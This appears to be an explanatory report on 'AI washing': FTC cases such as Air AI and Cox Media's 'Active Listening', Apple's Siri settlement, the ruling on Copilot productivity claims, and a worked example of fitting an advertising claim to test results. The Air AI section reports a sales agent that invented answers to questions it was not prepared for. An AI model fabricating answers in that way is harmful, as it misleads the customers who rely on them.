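On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply (LexBlog, 2024). They targeted a tool that could write fake customer reviews, companies that promised people an income from AI-run online shops, and DoNotPay. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

The law firm DLA Piper, in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), counts a case announced in May 2026 as the thirteenth about AI washing since 2024. Troutman still gave the total as 13 in late August 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the FTC started more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone. That doesn't fit DLA Piper's tally, in which a case from late August 2025 was only the fourth of that year.

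About half of the cases concern money-making schemes. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) counts seven that involved business opportunities or coaching, and the only later case did not. Most of the other six concern whether a product worked. The split could be slightly different, because DLA Piper gives no starting date for its count.

The table shows eight of the cases. The outcomes come from the FTC, DLA Piper, Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and, for Evolv, the trade site Everything-PR.

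| Seller | What it advertised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | Payment, a ban on deceptive "AI lawyer" claims, and notices to past subscribers |
| Evolv | A weapons scanner used in schools | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| accessiBe | Software to make websites meet accessibility guidelines | $1 million |
| Workado | A detector of AI-written text | Must have evidence for its claims; no payment |
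| Cox Media Group and two partners | Advertising targeted with overheard conversations | $930,000 |
| Click Profit | Online shops run with an "AI-backed bot" | Judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, partly suspended |
| Growth Cave | Software to automate an online teaching business | Ban on false claims that AI will raise profits |
| Air AI | Agents to replace sales staff, and licences to resell them | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable |

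The first five cases concern products and services and the last three money-making schemes, but the categories overlap because a scheme can depend on software that doesn't work. Growth Cave, for example, claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running a course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, book their own appointments and type in the messages to customers.

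### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

The FTC sued Air AI, which sold a telephone agent to entrepreneurs and small businesses. DLA Piper thinks the case may be the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of AI agents, or over a promise to replace employees. The details here come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), and no court has tested them because the case ended in a settlement.

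Air AI advertised that its agent "can do the entire job of a full time agent" without training, management or motivation. The company claimed that the agent could talk on the phone like a real person for up to 40 minutes, with perfect recall, and act on its own in more than 5,000 applications. One marketing video compared it with an average sales representative, who takes holidays, needs 3.2 months to reach full performance and costs $115,000 to replace. According to the video, the agent would perform above average from the start and cost less every year.

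Air AI also called its product "the world's most sophisticated conversational AI", which might count as puffery on its own. The other claims are testable statements of fact. For example, a tester could give the agent and ten sales representatives the same customer list and compare the appointments they book in the first week.

The FTC alleged that some buyers never received the agent and that, for others, it often couldn't place calls, schedule appointments, record an email address or answer questions accurately. Buyers had to write an answer in advance for every question a customer might ask, which contradicts the claim that the agent needed no training or management.

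One buyer spent months preparing an agent to answer a building company's customers. The agent read aloud parts of the script that it wasn't supposed to say and hung up moments after people answered. When asked a question he hadn't prepared it for, it made up an answer. He decided he couldn't show it to the company.

These are customers' experiences, so they don't show how often the agent failed. A buyer choosing between products would want a failure rate, but the FTC doesn't need one to show that a seller lacked evidence for "above average performance".

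Air AI sold the software in a package with coaching for $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell the agent for $25,000 to $100,000. It promised buyers of the package that they would at least double their money within six months or get a full refund. The FTC alleged that it rarely paid these refunds. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers that the company was out of cash, but it kept selling licences. Individual customers lost up to $100,000 according to the complaint, or up to $250,000 according to DLA Piper's account of the case.

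In the settlement, announced in March 2026, Air AI and its owners accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and a judgment of $18 million. The FTC suspended most of the judgment because the defendants couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. The FTC estimated in its complaint that customers had paid about $19 million, so they would get back roughly 26 cents for every $100 they paid. A buyer is therefore much better off testing the agent before signing than relying on the FTC afterwards.

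### Cox Media's "Active Listening"

Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's tally involve claims made to other businesses. In the thirteenth case, the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of deceiving small businesses about an advertising service called Active Listening. The firms said their AI tool detected relevant conversations through smart devices and used them to target ads at people in a chosen area, and that those people had agreed to it.

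The FTC alleged that the firms had no such tool, no voice data and no consent. They bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Here the claim was false, so the strength of the evidence hardly mattered. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports the FTC's view that the service would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised.

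The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox misleading marketing material. An AI developer that gives resellers a slide saying its agent "replaces your refund team" could face the same charge, even if the developer never speaks to a customer. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on August 27. Cox must pay $880,000 and each of the other firms $25,000, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

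### The White House instruction and the Rytr order

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the FTC to make sure its investigations didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that did.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake reviews. Rytr had agreed in 2024 to stop offering any service that generates customer reviews. The FTC concluded that its original complaint had not described a violation of the law. According to the law firm Skadden, the FTC had reopened and cancelled an order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

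The complaint against Rytr was about what customers might do with a working tool, not about exaggerated claims of its abilities, so cancelling the order did not loosen the rule on capability claims. The FTC said at the time that it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. It then settled with Growth Cave and Air AI and brought the Cox case. In April 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators that the agency would keep acting against deceptive AI claims but shouldn't become a general regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

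### Apple's Siri features

Apple presented a more capable Siri at its developer event in June 2024 and advertised it alongside the iPhone 16 that autumn. The phones went on sale without the new features. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, according to Fortune (2026).

The advertising industry's National Advertising Division examined Apple's statement that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, was "available now". It found that the statement conveyed to buyers that the new Siri would be ready at launch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, Apple replied that nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features were available and that it had always said more would follow. The finding and the reply can both be correct, because part of Apple Intelligence was available, but a buyer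 who had seen the Siri advertisements would reasonably expect "available now" to include Siri.

Customers sued Apple, arguing that they had paid too much for their phones. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has given the settlement only preliminary approval, and its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 17, 2026) expressly makes no finding on the merits. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that the judge later set the final hearing for February 24, 2027. Apple won't pay any claims before final approval.

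Troutman cites the settlement as proof that advertising AI features too early creates legal exposure. The settlement does show that doing so can be expensive, but it isn't a ruling, so it doesn't establish that Apple's advertisements broke the law.

Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reports that experts for the customers' lawyers estimated the overpayment at $61.06 per phone. For roughly 37 million eligible phones, that comes to about $2.3 billion, nine times the $250 million settlement. The lawyers still expect claimants to receive the full $61.06 or more, because most owners won't file a claim. Lake cites a calculation that payments would fall to $25 if owners claimed for 7 million phones, which implies that about $175 million is left after fees and costs. That would cover $61.06 each for some 2.9 million phones, or 8% of the eligible phones.

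### Copilot and the feeling of being productive

In June 2025 the National Advertising Division ruled on Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Microsoft had advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. The division accepted that Microsoft's study showed users felt more productive, but not that it supported a claim about actual productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it.

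A company buying thousands of licences wants its staff to get more work done and would probably read the percentages as evidence of that, even if Microsoft objected that it had only reported what users said. Users' impressions can be wrong about output, as in METR's trial, where developers felt faster while working more slowly. To support a claim about output, Microsoft would need something like a randomised comparison of finished work. The survey supports a narrower claim, such as "70% of the users we surveyed felt more productive after ten weeks".

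Fleischaker's list of recurring problems the division has found in AI advertising includes productivity claims based on users' perceptions, misleading demonstrations, and features advertised before their release. The division's recommendations aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers can refer to them.

### Competitors and investors

A company that loses sales to a rival's false advertising can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law. It has to show that the rival's advertising made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was material and tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, and that it harmed or is likely to harm the company. If the statement is literally false, as when a product sold as "AI-powered" contains no AI, the court can presume that it deceived people. If it is only misleading, the company usually needs a consumer survey to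 show deception.

A competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can also act because the seller had no evidence for it. But a competitor can sue as soon as a campaign starts and ask the court to stop the campaign before trial. The competitor may also recover damages and the seller's profits.

Exaggerated claims can mislead investors too. The SEC brought early cases of this kind against two investment advisers in 2024, and has since made false statements about AI a priority for one of its enforcement units. Fleischaker adds that shareholders filed several lawsuits in 2026 accusing public companies of AI washing. These cases depend on what a company told investors, so a statement on an earnings call can matter as much as an advertisement.

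### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are, and by which measures. The instructions will also have to describe known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. A refund agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

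The duty applies even if the provider never advertises an accuracy figure. For hiring software, this could give an employer a documented result to check against its own applicants. But providers still have some choice of measure, and software can score well on overall accuracy while rejecting many good candidates.

This duty has not taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

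EU consumer law already prohibits misleading advertising. Authorities or courts can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't produce any.

### Whether enforcement misses the largest companies

Critics can fairly object that the FTC pursues small sellers while the leading AI laboratories make claims that reach far more people. None of the eight sellers in the table develops leading AI models. Cox is a large media company, but it was selling advertising.

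The FTC has reasons to start with sellers like Air AI. A customer who pays $30,000 for software that can't make a phone call is harmed more than one who pays $20 for a chatbot that is slightly worse than advertised. The first case is also easier to prove, because developers' published scores are often accurate, as Epoch AI's comparison showed, and the misleading part tends to be the choice of tests or the wording around the score.

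The law on refunds probably pushes the FTC in the same direction. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC had used for most consumer refunds doesn't authorise them, as the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. The FTC can still seek money in court from sellers that break certain rules, including those on business opportunities and telemarketing. It accused Air AI of breaking both. Its case against Cox relied only on the general ban on deception, so if Cox had refused to settle, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then file a second case in federal court to get refunds.

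Apple's $250 million payment is far more than Cox, accessiBe and Air AI have to pay combined, but it resulted from a customer lawsuit. The National Advertising Division has also challenged Apple, Google and Microsoft, but it can only make recommendations.

The FTC has also begun investigating the leading developers. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, reported an inquiry in September into accountability and consumer safety, which may or may not lead to cases about advertised capabilities. In July the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could be deceiving users, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The policy could affect large developers, but it concerns the accuracy of outputs and wouldn't require evidence for benchmark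 claims.

The objection is therefore largely right about the FTC's capability cases so far, but less right about the law as a whole. Nobody has measured how often small and large companies make false claims, so we can't conclude from this that the FTC has treated small sellers unfairly.

### Rewriting a claim to fit its evidence

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent wants to advertise that it "replaces your refund team". Its only evidence is the test on the kitchen shop's 200 requests, so it could write this instead:

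> In our pre-release test with one online kitchen shop, the agent correctly handled 144 of 150 ordinary refund requests and 30 of 50 difficult ones, such as gifts without an order number. Some correct results were refusals or handovers to staff. Refunds above $200 need an employee's approval.

The new version gives the number of requests, so readers can see that the test was small. With 150 ordinary requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 96% success rate runs from roughly 93% to 99%. Another shop's customers might also ask for different things. The new version reports the difficult cases in the same sentence as the ordinary ones because a shop manager needs both figures to decide how many employees to keep.

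For a short headline, the vendor could use "96% of ordinary refund requests handled correctly in our test", with the result for difficult requests directly below in same-size type. It shouldn't add "saves $4 per request" until it has measured the saving in a working shop. No further testing would support "replaces your refund team" for this version, because the agent is designed to pass some cases to that team.
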